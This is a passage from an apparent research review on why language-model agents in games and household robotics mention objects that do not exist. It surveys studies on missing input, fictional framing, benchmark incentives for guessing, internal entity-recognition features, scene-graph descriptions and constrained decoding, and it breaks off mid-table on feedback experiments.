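Losing track of where a claim came from can explain why agents keep repeating a false one, but not why an agent first made it. To test this explanation, the program could mark every line in an agent's memory as "seen", "told" or "guessed". If lost sources are the problem, these labels should make agents repeat fewer inventions but hardly change the number of new ones. Giving agents a full inventory should reduce new inventions much more than the labels do.

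Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied how well models track who believes what. They used six recorded conversations between a director with an incomplete map and a searcher in the building. After every utterance, three models and a group of people wrote down what each speaker believed, using only the dialogue. Another group of people did the same with video from the searcher's head camera, and their answers were the standard for comparison.

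Claude Sonnet 4 departed from that standard most often, with up to 745 discrepancies in one conversation. Many were plausible beliefs that neither the dialogue nor the video supported. The people without video rarely added such beliefs, although they did contradict the standard and leave things out.

A language model counted the discrepancies unreliably. In the one conversation the researchers checked, 383 of its 528 verdicts on Claude were correct, as were 98 of its 187 verdicts on the people without video. Claude still had about four times as many confirmed discrepancies as those people. Some of that difference may be due to length, since a longer record offers more opportunities for error.

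A model that attributes its own inference to a speaker may have mixed up two sources, as this account predicts, or it may have invented the belief. The study supports the account only indirectly because it did not vary how the dialogue marked its sources.

### Things that exist because a story names them

Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, where a writer can add an object to the world by mentioning it, and readers will accept it. A novelist who writes "She put the kettle on" does not need to check whether the house has a kettle. A prompt that casts the model as a village healer looks like the start of a story, and inventing a stone tower is a good way to continue it. But a player who follows the healer's directions will look for a tower that does not exist.

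Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training should stop confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, as when a user asks for fiction. A game character often has to provide both fiction and accurate information in one reply, because the player wants an entertaining healer and also wants to know where the island is.

No direct experimental evidence shows that fictional framing causes agents to invent objects. The caves, hidden treasure and underground bunkers that agents invented on the empty grid are common in adventure stories, which suggests that framing may play a part. But the prompts did not ask for a story, and a model with no other information might produce such objects anyway.

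Researchers could give a model the same facts in two formats, once as a role-play and once as a maintenance log. If fiction is responsible, the log should contain fewer invented objects. It should contain about as many if the cause is missing input, but they should be more mundane, perhaps a fence instead of a treasure. Researchers could also ask the model, outside the role, which objects its input listed. An accurate answer would mean the information was available and the role had kept it out of the dialogue.

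### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make false statements for two reasons. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Later training leaves many of these errors in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

The pretraining argument is a mathematical proof. It compares producing valid statements with the easier job of recognizing them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Make a quiz in which half the items come from the training text and half are random errors. The model "marks" a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If it marks a share m of the items wrongly, the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

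2m − |V|/|E| − δ

δ is the difference between how often the model's own text falls above the threshold and how often the training text does. It is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gets a fifth of the quiz wrong and δ is zero, at least 0.4 − 2/364, or about 39%, of its statements about birthdays are errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues also prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

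The contents of a particular house are just as arbitrary, but the theorem does not quite apply to them. Under the theorem, each pair of prompt and reply is either valid or an error. Yet after the same prompt, "The kettle is in the next room" may be true in one house and false in another. Kalai and colleagues call this problem latent context and leave it to future work, so their theory doesn't cover the most basic case of missing input, where the prompt does not determine the answer.

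Their argument about tests carries over more easily. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models, which score a model's outputs during later training, learn from human raters who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

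Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers should lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which does not match its own formula.) An agent with a 60% chance of being right about the kettle next door would lose 0.6 points on average by reporting it, so it should say it hasn't checked.

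The proof and the survey of benchmarks show that the incentive exists, but the paper includes no training experiment that measures its effect. It does reprint an OpenAI graph showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. But it also cites several forms of later training that reduced hallucinations.

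The argument has a further gap when applied to agents. Household benchmarks usually score whether the cup ends up on the shelf, not whether each message is true, so rewards for guessing on exams would have to affect how a model writes to its partner. Yeke and colleagues' results make that plausible, since GPT-5.4 Mini abstained far more often when the prompt listed the situations in which it should. But that prompt would also help a model that had simply accepted the user's premise.

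A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same quiz questions, one with ordinary scoring and one with deductions for wrong answers, and place both in a house with an unopened room. If the second copy mentioned fewer objects it had no evidence for, that would show that the training carries over from the quiz to the house.

Researchers also disagree about whether training could eliminate the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. The equivalent for objects is an agent that mentions only what is in its log of observations and messages. It would make no unsupported references, but its conversation might be rather limited.

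### How models keep track of what exists

The six explanations describe a model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers have studied how models represent people and things internally, starting with whether a model can detect from a sentence that something does not exist.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on sentences such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." A later sentence can sensibly begin "The dog follows him" but not "The cat follows him". The models usually gave the sensible continuation a higher probability, but much less reliably than people chose it. In 52% of cases, the smallest GPT-2 model gave the higher probability to the same noun regardless of which animal John owned, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

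Schuster and Linzen also had the two largest models write their own continuations. After a sentence in which Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed." More than 20% of each model's continuations referred to something the sentence had not introduced. This rate does not apply to ordinary text, because they made every continuation begin with "The", which encourages references to earlier nouns. The result is also limited to models from 2019 and 2020.

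The result is still relevant to agents' memories, because a note that there is no dishwasher puts the word "dishwasher" into the prompt. For those early models, at least, such a denial could be enough to make them name the missing object. If the object were unusual for a kitchen, expectations about kitchens would not explain the error.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, smaller networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active almost only on names the model could recall facts about, and others almost only on unfamiliar names. The same features distinguished known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. "Michael Jordan" activated the feature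 for known names, and the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated the one for unknown names.

They then changed the features to see whether the model's behavior changed. The intervention replaces the model's internal state x at a given point with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and removing the feature from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. They used random features as a comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the feature affects whether the model answers and doesn't merely accompany refusals.

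Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it has too little information. Features for known names suppress that circuit, so Claude answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines those about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude wrote that Batkin played chess. The model can also make up an answer without intervention if it recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. *HalluSAE* (2026) also links individual features to particular errors, including confusion between entities.

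A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. Before a model produced the first word of an answer, its internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones. Given a random pair of one famous and one invented name, a simple measure of this activity identified which was which at least 95% of the time. Yet across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models declined only twice and hedged once. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for a one-sentence answer and did not mention declining.

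These findings concern names from the training data and do not show how a model represents whether an object is in the room. The word "kettle" is familiar to all these models, whether or not the house has one. If the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way for ordinary nouns, familiarity could even suppress the caution a model should show about a kettle it has not observed. That is speculation, but researchers could test it by comparing the same features for kettles that are present, absent and unmentioned.

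### No world model, or one that goes unused?

Some researchers think these errors show that language models lack a world model. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition of world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of entities in some part of the world. Worden argues that language models have no stable representation of the common ground they share with a user. He also argues that developers should build world models with conventional software, because nobody can predict a large neural network's behavior well enough to guarantee its safety.

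Worden's argument is about reliable engineering and doesn't include an experiment on how models represent objects. A network could contain a useful representation of a room even if nobody could prove that it would always work. But if "persistent" in Marcus's definition means lasting from one call to the next, a stateless language model on its own fails the definition almost automatically. An agent can still meet it, because the program around the model may keep a list of rooms and objects.

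The opposing view is that the model often has the relevant information but does not use it. Schuster and Linzen discuss earlier work in which probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activity, recovered the states of objects in a story with high accuracy. Schuster and Linzen suggest that the probes may have learned shortcuts, because their training data closely resembled the test data. Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes.

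*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) studied models that had to learn new meanings from their prompts alone. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled to use the new meanings in later tasks even when their internal activity encoded those meanings. Leading reasoning models had some success but were still far from perfect.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), a reply to the earlier study, tested models that had to infer a hidden graph (a set of points with connections between them) from observations in the prompt. After a few worked examples, the models could use the representation they had formed. The failure in the earlier study therefore need not be permanent. But the examples also changed the representation itself, so they may have improved it as well as taught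 the models to use it.

A model can also retrieve a fact too late to use it. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes experiments by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University with questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" Models easily identified Stevie Wonder, but when that result took too long to move through the network's layers, too little computation remained to find his mother.

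In at least some cases where the prompt contains the answer, the evidence favors a failure to use that information. The task marked "in progress" is an example, although *EnvSimBench* did not look inside the models to see whether they had encoded the status correctly. On the empty grid, the model had no description of its surroundings, so even a perfect internal model could have represented them only as unknown.

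To answer this question for household agents, researchers could probe a model just as it writes "The stove is still on" after reading that the house has no stove. If the probe can recover the stove's absence, they could strengthen that signal and see whether the model stops mentioning the stove. If it does, the model had the information but failed to use it. If no probe can find the information, the model may never have represented it.

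A simpler intervention, putting an accurate record of the agent's surroundings in the prompt, would also help distinguish the two views. This should prevent most false references if agents mainly lack such a record, but some will remain, however good the record is, if models often fail to use what is already in the prompt.

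## Does describing the world to the agent keep its speech accurate?

In *Empowering NPC Dialogue with Environmental Context Using LLMs and Panoramic Images*, Radež and Bohak (2026) asked two versions of a game character to describe an indoor room. The version without information about the room described an ancient woodland with mushrooms and wildflowers. The version with a list of nearby objects talked about a cupboard, a brazier and some scattered coins. Giving the agent a description of its surroundings can therefore prevent errors as large as describing a room as a woodland.

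It is less certain that a description keeps the details of an agent's speech accurate. The description can be out of date, incomplete or wrong, and models add to it or ignore it. Researchers have also rarely checked whether the speech is accurate. Most studies test whether people like the dialogue, whether a robot finishes its task or whether a model can answer questions about where it has been.

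### From a tree of places to sentences

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known example, a small town called Smallville with 25 agents that ran on GPT-3.5. The environment stores the town as a tree, with the town at the root, then houses and shops, then rooms, and finally objects such as stoves. Each branch means that one thing contains another, so a program can turn the branch from "kitchen" to "stove" into the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen".

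Each agent has its own copy of part of the tree. The copy starts with the agent's home, workplace and the shops it often visits, and the program adds new areas as the agent enters them. When the agent leaves an area, that part of its copy stops updating until the agent returns. If a housemate empties a full refrigerator while the agent is out, the agent's copy will still show it as full.

The program uses the tree mainly to decide where an action should happen. When Eddy Lin, a music student, planned a short walk, the model received a list of the six areas he knew and chose his family's house. It then chose the garden from a list of what the house contained. Because the model picks from a list at every level, it is unlikely to send Eddy somewhere that doesn't exist.

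Speech works differently, because the dialogue prompts that Park and colleagues print contain no list of places or objects. They give the time, a summary of the agent, what it is doing and has just observed, and a summary of its memories about the other speaker. An object can still enter a conversation through a memory, because the program records whatever is within an agent's view. But the program scores each memory for how recently the agent last used it, how important the model rated it, and how closely it matches the current situation, and retrieves only the highest-scoring ones that fit in the prompt. An agent can therefore talk about a kitchen when its prompt doesn't include the accurate description of that kitchen stored in its tree.

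Park and colleagues checked some of the agents' claims. After two days of game time, they asked every agent whether it knew each of the others and searched its memories for evidence. Of 453 answers, 6 (1.3%) were hallucinated. The 453 are probably only the answers in which an agent claimed to know someone. About 222 of the 300 possible pairs knew each other by then, which would give about 444 such answers, two per pair. The researchers also found a source for every agent's claim to have heard about a party or a candidate for mayor.

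This is a test for unsupported claims, and the result is good for a 2023 model. But the questions were about people and news, so the 1.3% does not measure how often the agents invented objects, and a yes-or-no question gives an agent little room to invent anything. In longer answers, agents embellished what they knew. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. The neighbor existed, but the model had taken the book from the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

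Other errors came from properties that the descriptions left out. The college dormitory's bathroom was for one person, but some agents assumed it had room for several, as dormitory bathrooms usually do, and walked in while somebody else was using it. Some agents also entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggest adding such facts to the description, for example by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". That would probably work, but a developer has to know which facts the model will otherwise guess wrong.

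### Which parts of a description help?

Before agents like these existed, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, tested the parts of a description separately. They paid people online to write 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters for a game called LIGHT, and then to play the characters in almost 11,000 conversations. A model had to pick the line that a person had actually written next from a list of 20, of which the other 19 were random. The model was a version of BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained it with different inputs:

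| Input | Correct line picked |
|---|---|
| dialogue so far | 68.1% |
| dialogue and object descriptions | 68.2% |
| dialogue and location | 70.6% |
| dialogue, actions and gestures | 73.2% |
| dialogue and the speaker's persona | 73.3% |
| everything | 76.0% |

Object descriptions made almost no difference on their own. Urbanek and colleagues suggest that there were too many objects, and that their descriptions were too long, for the model to connect them to a line of dialogue. People may also rarely mention the objects around them, so a list of those objects would seldom help to identify what they said. The score does not measure false references. A model could pick the right line 76% of the time and name absent objects in many of its wrong choices.

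Describing a location to a model can make its dialogue more plausible without making it accurate. In one example, the conversation stays the same and only the location changes, from a fish stall in a port to a desert. A friend wonders what there is to eat. At the stall, the model's character asks whether the friend is also shopping for fish, and in the desert it replies that this is the wrong place to look. The location clearly influenced the choice of line. But when the friend asks what brings the character to the desert, it answers that it wandered in the heat "until I found your Oasis". The model had picked a line that suits deserts in general, though the description of this one mentions sand, rocks, some remains and broken wagons, but no oasis.

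### The whole list, or a summary with a way to look things up

Current models can write their own lines and read much longer prompts, so many developers put a description of the world into every prompt. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters that run on language models. In the most common design, a single prompt contains the character's persona, the recent conversation, some rules and a summary of the world.

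Of the 42 papers, 29 supply world state to the model, and 26 list hallucination and factual inconsistency as an open problem. At least 13 papers must do both, since 29 and 26 add up to 55, so many researchers who supply world state still consider the problem unsolved. Mian and colleagues do not report the exact overlap, and a paper can list a problem without measuring it. These counts don't measure whether characters given a description of the world make fewer false statements than characters without one.

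A full list of objects has drawbacks even if it is accurate. Mian and colleagues found that systems for talking to players usually reduce the world to a flat list of objects, without their relative positions. A character may then know that there is a barrel and a table but have to guess which is behind the other. A full list can also give an agent too much information. In the house with the closed door, it would include the kettle that neither agent has seen. Agent A's remark about the kettle would then be true and supported, which a household helper's owner wants, but in a mystery game, a villager who can describe the contents of a locked chest may spoil the plot.

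*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Thea, a harness that controls robots and gives the model a shorter description it can query. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its prompts and runs its tools. Thea keeps a scene graph that stores each object's name (such as cup_2), position, size, confidence score and picture, and the time the robot last saw it. The graph also records which objects are on, inside or near others.

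Before every call to the model, Thea writes a new summary of this graph. The summary lists every object with its rough position, its confidence score and how recently it was seen. It leaves out the pictures, the sizes and most of the relations, but the model can request them with tools. If a user asks for the red cup and the summary lists three cups, the model can fetch their pictures and compare the colors.

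Leaving something out of the summary is harmless only if the model queries for it. Wang and colleagues argue that an omission requires an extra query but does not cause a failure. However, a model that assumes cup_2 is red has no reason to look at the cup's picture, and the agents that Jiang and colleagues studied often acted on assumptions they could have checked.

In the published demonstrations, Thea responded well to missing objects by asking the user or searching. When a user requested a bottle of water and the scene graph contained none, the robot asked which of the visible drinks the user would like instead, and fetched it. When a power bank was missing from the graph, the robot opened a cabinet's drawers one after another until it found the power bank. But a few demonstrations can't show how often the robot responds this way.

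With GPT-5.5 making its decisions, Thea also had a higher success rate than the other systems at each of three levels of difficulty (five systems at the two easier levels and four at the hardest). That result is weak evidence that the summary helped, because Thea also checked the outcome of each action and could retry failed ones. Wang and colleagues did not score the accuracy of what the robot told its users.

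### A description made from pictures

A game engine has a list of its objects, but the names can be useless to a character, and a real home has no such list. Radež and Bohak therefore placed a virtual camera at their game character's eye level and took four pictures, facing left, right, front and behind. An image-tagging model named what it found in each. The program grouped these tags by direction and added the engine's own list of objects within 10 meters, with their directions. GPT-4 received both lists and instructions to play a wise figure who gives out quests in a medieval fantasy world.

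Fifty-eight people compared the two versions of the character. They saw panoramas of an indoor and an outdoor scene, along with both versions' answers to four questions about each scene. For every question, they chose the more appropriate answer and rated it. They chose the version with the description 371 times out of 464 (80%).

This measures preference, which can differ greatly from accuracy. Of the 58 participants, 11 chose the answer about a woodland as the more appropriate description of an indoor room they had just seen. They rated it 3.81 out of 5 on average, while the 47 who chose the answer about the room rated theirs 3.65. Different people gave these ratings, so the small gap means little, but some participants evidently liked an inaccurate answer.

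The comparison also put the character without a description at a disadvantage. Its instructions were to describe the objects around the player from a list of directions, but it had no list, and the instructions did not include the option of admitting it didn't know. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 would invent objects when the list was missing, but a character with better instructions might have invented far fewer.

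The character that was given a description of the world also invented things. One participant complained that an answer included "things which are not in the scene", but didn't say which answer. When a player asked whether anything looked out of place, the character pointed to a few coins that were "surprisingly shiny", with sharper engravings than the others. The lists gave the objects' names and directions but not how worn they were. The coins were real, so this is an unsupported claim about their condition rather than a false reference, but a player may well waste time looking for the shiny ones.

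In an earlier trial, the character had only the image tags. A player asked what the objects near an altar might be for, and the character described a dagger, a book of spells, a chalice and an "orb of prophecy". The published extract from the tags includes an altar and candles but none of these. The question assumed there were interesting objects near the altar, which may have encouraged the model to supply some.

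The same trial also shows how separate pictures can cause one object to be tagged twice. The tags listed an altar on the right and another behind the character, and the character gave each its own appearance and history. There may have been two altars, but the four pictures meet at their edges, and a single altar that extended across an edge would have produced the same tags.

### When the description is out of date

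Radež and Bohak generate their description while the developer is building the game, so if a player later burns the cupboard, the character will still describe it. The Minecraft character Alaric had the same problem once he was no longer at the location given in his prompt. The obvious remedy is to rebuild the description for every reply. Mian and colleagues mention a system, GROMIT, that constructs a new scene graph from the current scene at each call so that errors can't build up in memory.

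Rebuilding works when the program can read the whole world state, but a robot can update its graph only from what it sees or does. If somebody takes a cup from the kitchen while Thea's robot is in another room, the graph will keep the cup in the kitchen until the robot looks again. Recording when the robot last saw each object helps, but the model still has to estimate whether the object has moved since. A sink the robot saw yesterday is almost certainly still there, whereas a cup it saw an hour ago may be in the dishwasher.

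Old text can also remain in the prompt after the description is updated. Thea replaces its summary before every decision but keeps earlier messages and tool results, at least until the conversation gets too long. The prompt can therefore contain a ten-minute-old remark that the cup is on the table and a current summary that places it elsewhere. The system prompt includes rules about which source to use for which purpose, but Wang and colleagues do not report how reliably the model follows them.

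The robot's own actions are another source of errors. When Thea tries to pick up a cup, a second model compares the camera images with a description of what success should look like. If it confirms the pickup, the program records that the robot is holding the cup and removes the cup from the table. Wang and colleagues tested this second model on 90 moments from robot runs, divided equally between successful, failed and unfinished actions. It was right in 93.3% of cases, and all six errors were actions it wrongly classified as successful, 2 of the 30 failed ones and 4 of the 30 unfinished ones. After an error like that, the graph would list a cup in an empty gripper, and the robot could tell its user something false while reporting the graph accurately.

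### When the description is wrong from the start

A team at the Indian AI Research Organisation measured how many mistakes a model makes when it builds a description from images. Its two 2026 studies use the same simulated houses, so they aren't independent. An agent walks through two to seven rooms. For each image along the way, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) lists the objects, their relations and the room. A program then merges these lists into one scene graph of the whole walk.

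Pandey, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory*, compared the graphs with the simulator's own record. They also wrote a simple program that used fixed rules to answer multiple-choice questions from a graph alone, such as which room contained a bed. The share it answered correctly shows how much useful information the graph had kept. They then made a series of repairs:

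| Scene graphs | Listed objects that were in view | Objects in view that were listed | Questions answered from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 45.8% | 24.1% | 27.2% |
| sharper images and a new prompt with a fixed list of object names | 47.5% | 50.1% | 36.2% |
| also with rules that rename or delete unreliable types of object | 65.7% | 49.2% | 35.2% |
| also with rooms separated at doors | 65.7% | 49.2% | 37.4% |
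| the same, but with fewer deletions | 57.1% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

(The first two percentages count types of object in each image, so three chairs count once.)

Even with all the repairs, the graphs missed about half of the object types in view, and about a third of the types they listed for an image were not in it. Some of those were elsewhere in the house. But in the original graphs, 57% of the wrong entries were for object types that appeared nowhere along the agent's route. An agent that repeated one of these entries would probably make a false reference. A check against the agent's own record would not catch it, because the record contains the same mistake.

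Removing 25 unreliable types of object eliminated many wrong entries, but it also removed real objects, and the program could then answer slightly fewer questions. A developer who mostly wants to prevent false references might still accept this trade-off. If a real sofa is missing from the agent's record, the agent can still truthfully say that it hasn't seen one, but if the record contains an imaginary sofa, the agent will direct people to something that isn't there.

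Recording objects in the wrong room caused a surprisingly large drop in the share of questions the program could answer. The program files each object under the room the agent is standing in. If A stands in the kitchen and sees the hallway lamp through an open door, the program records the lamp as being in the kitchen. Pandey and colleagues isolated this effect by using graphs from the simulator's own records, in which every object was correct. The share of questions the program could answer fell from 80.4% to 59.9% when it filed objects under the agent's room instead of their own.

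### When the model ignores the description

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?*, tested whether a model uses the scene graph it receives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer 800 multiple-choice questions about 200 walks. The model saw a blank image when it answered, so it could know about the walk only from its memory. Some versions received the graph as text and others as a set of numerical vectors, one for each room or type of object. Route questions were about order and number, such as whether the agent saw a sink before a houseplant. The rest were about what was where.

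| Memory | All questions | Route | What was where |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.8% | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| graph as vectors | 67.1% | 63.1% | 69.4% |
| graph as text | 75.9% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| text and vectors | 76.9% | 86.3% | 71.5% |
| text from the simulator's own records | 83.4% | 93.1% | 77.9% |

Text helped the model greatly with questions about the route but hardly at all with questions about where objects were, which an agent needs to know when it talks about them. The model did well on the object questions without any memory because it had learned typical answers in training. It correctly identified the room where the agent had seen an object, such as a bed, 83% of the time, both with the text and with no information about the house. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that an agent has used its description, since guesses about an ordinary house are often right.

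To test whether the model was using its memory or guessing, Garg and colleagues gave it the memory of a different walk and counted how many answers changed. When they swapped the text, 203 of the 800 answers changed and accuracy fell by 16.4 points, to below the model's score with no memory. The model was clearly using the text, even when it described the wrong walk. When they swapped the vectors and left the correct text in place, only 12 answers changed. Rerunning the test with nothing swapped changed 9, so the vectors apparently had no effect on the answers. A model that had only the vectors did use them a little, since swapping them lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points overall and 6.5 on route questions.

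This is fairly good news for developers who describe the world in words, though it also means a wrong description can be worse than none. But the model was small, the researchers had trained it specifically for these questions, and it only had to choose an answer. A large model that improvises dialogue might rely less on its description, and *EnvSimBench* includes several cases where leading models contradicted a state they had received.

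The text helped less on longer walks. It added 15.5 points when the agent had passed through one door, but only 7.5 with three doors and 8.5 with four or more. Text from the simulator's records added at least 15 points on walks of every length, so length itself may not be the main reason. Garg and colleagues think it more likely that mistakes in the graphs accumulate along the way. The text was also fairly short, because the program kept no more than 12 types of object per room and 24 relations, which avoids overloading the prompt but leaves things out.

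A description can also hurt performance when the model has a better source. Pandey and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, images from video scans of real rooms and asked it 2,362 questions about them. With the images alone it scored 47.3. Adding a scene graph of the same room as text lowered the score to 44.0, and adding the graph of a different room lowered it to 43.8. Because the two drops were so similar, the problem may have been the extra text itself rather than its content. The graphs came from only 16 images per room and lacked some of the repairs, so better ones might have helped. The model also had images of the room, unlike an agent talking about a room it has left.

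Researchers could use the swap to test conversation too, by giving agent A the description of a different house, asking it the same questions as before, and comparing the objects it mentions. If A still brings up a stove when neither description includes one, the stove comes from what the model has learned about kitchens. If A's objects change along with the description, A is using the description, and the accuracy of its speech depends mostly on whether the description is right.

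## Can a false reference be caught before it does harm?

Even with a good description in its prompt, a model will sometimes name an object that isn't there. Developers can try to catch these errors by limiting what the model can write, by checking its text before anyone acts on it, or by making the recipient more cautious. They can also train the model to make fewer errors. Some of these methods work very well for plans. One recent checker raised the share of instructions that GPT-5.6 Sol planned successfully in a simulated home from 25% to 99%. But its automatic repairs add forgotten steps, such as opening a cupboard. Messages are also harder to check than plans.

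### Choosing from a fixed list

If someone has spilled a drink and asks a robot for help, a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, whether or not there is one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, prevented this by not letting the model write its own plan. Their system, SayCan, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At every step, the program calculates two numbers for each skill:

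- p(ℓ | i), the probability the language model gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step of instruction i;
- p(c | s, ℓ), the estimated chance that the robot can complete the skill from its current state s. A separate network learns this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The robot then performs the skill with the highest product. Suppose the model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3, but no sponge is in view, so their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

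SayCan was tested with Google's PaLM model on 101 instructions. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when the program ignored the chance of success. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen (64% versus 18%). Wrong estimates of what the robot could do still caused 35% of all errors.

The list rules out the vacuum cleaner, but because all the skills on it were movements, the robot had no way to tell the user that it couldn't find a sponge. SayCan also had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues found that it could handle some of these if the model first wrote a short explanation of the request. That explanation is free text, however, so it could mention a vacuum cleaner again.

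### A grammar that grows as the agent explores

A fixed list doesn't suit a house where the agent keeps finding new things. For its two Llama models, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* used constrained decoding, which restricts a model's next words to those a grammar permits. The program rebuilds the grammar before every call, using the agent's current world graph. In the house with the closed door, a shortened version for agent A might look like this, if A knows the layout but has seen only the kitchen:

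```
action    ::= Pick[object] | Navigate[place] | Explore[room] | Done[]
object    ::= cup_0
place     ::= object | furniture | room
furniture ::= table_0 | sink_0
room      ::= kitchen_0 | hallway_0 | third_room_0
```

A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens. At each token, the program rules out every continuation that can't lead to a permitted action. So A can't write an instruction to pick up a kettle until it has opened the door and the program has added the kettle to the grammar, but it can still explore the third room.

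Excluding a wrong object doesn't make the model choose a sensible action. Suppose that after writing "Pick[", the model would have named the kettle 80% of the time and the cup 10%. If the grammar allows only the cup, the model must name it, because it has already written "Pick[" and can no longer choose "Explore". The result is a valid action on the wrong object, much like the robot that turned on the shower when there was no washing machine.

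The study did not run the same model with and without the grammar, so the grammar's benefit is unknown. The researchers could not apply it to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or DeepSeek V3.2, which they accessed through an online service. Those models could name unknown objects in their actions, yet they completed 80.4% and 82.3% of tasks in the basic set-up, compared with 60.9% and 76.0% for the two Llamas, which used the grammar.

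The choice of list also determines which errors a grammar can prevent. A list of what A has observed blocks all of A's unsupported references. A list taken from the world state would block the stove but allow the kettle behind the closed door, so A could still make a lucky guess. The study used this second kind of list when agents predicted their partner's next action, so the grammar permitted every type of object in the house, including types that neither agent had found.

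### Why these limits do not work for speech

An action has a few slots for names, and each name should refer to something the agent can use. Conversation has no such slots, and people often need to mention absent things. If A could use only the nouns in its grammar, it could not send "There is no stove", "Have you seen a kettle?" or "I'll look for a kettle", or call the cup "the mug". But it could send "It's still on", which B might take to be about a stove.

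A developer could write sentence patterns with different rules. "Have you seen a ___?" could accept any noun, while "The ___ is on the ___" could accept only objects A knew about. This might be enough for brief status reports between robots, but it would make a game character tedious. Ordinary sentences also often ask about one object while assuming that another exists. Someone who asks "Is there a kettle next to the stove?" assumes there is a stove but not that there is a kettle.

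Even in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, the grammar covers only the action. The model's reasoning is ordinary text, and the program keeps it in the prompt for later steps. If the reasoning mentions a stove that doesn't exist, that mention will still be in the prompt at the next step.

### Telling the model what it got wrong

Another approach is to let the model write freely, then return the text with a correction. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on three small models, giving them tasks that did not match the objects in the scene. For general feedback, they told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to try again. For specific feedback, they wrote "The scene does not contain" and listed the absent objects the model had mentioned.

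These are the shares of planted absences that the models mentioned in VirtualHome, in percent:

| Model | Feedback | Distractor in the task | Needed object removed | None of the needed objects present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 60.5 | 36.6 | 66.5 |
| | general | 46.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 |
| | specific | 0.0 | 5.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 81.0 | 46.6 | 66.8 |
| | general | 65.5 | 43.0 | 60.6 |
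| | specific | 5.3 | 19.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B | none | 72.7 | 47.6 | 70.7 |
| | general | 47.7 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| | specific | 0.3 | 17.4 | 42.4 |

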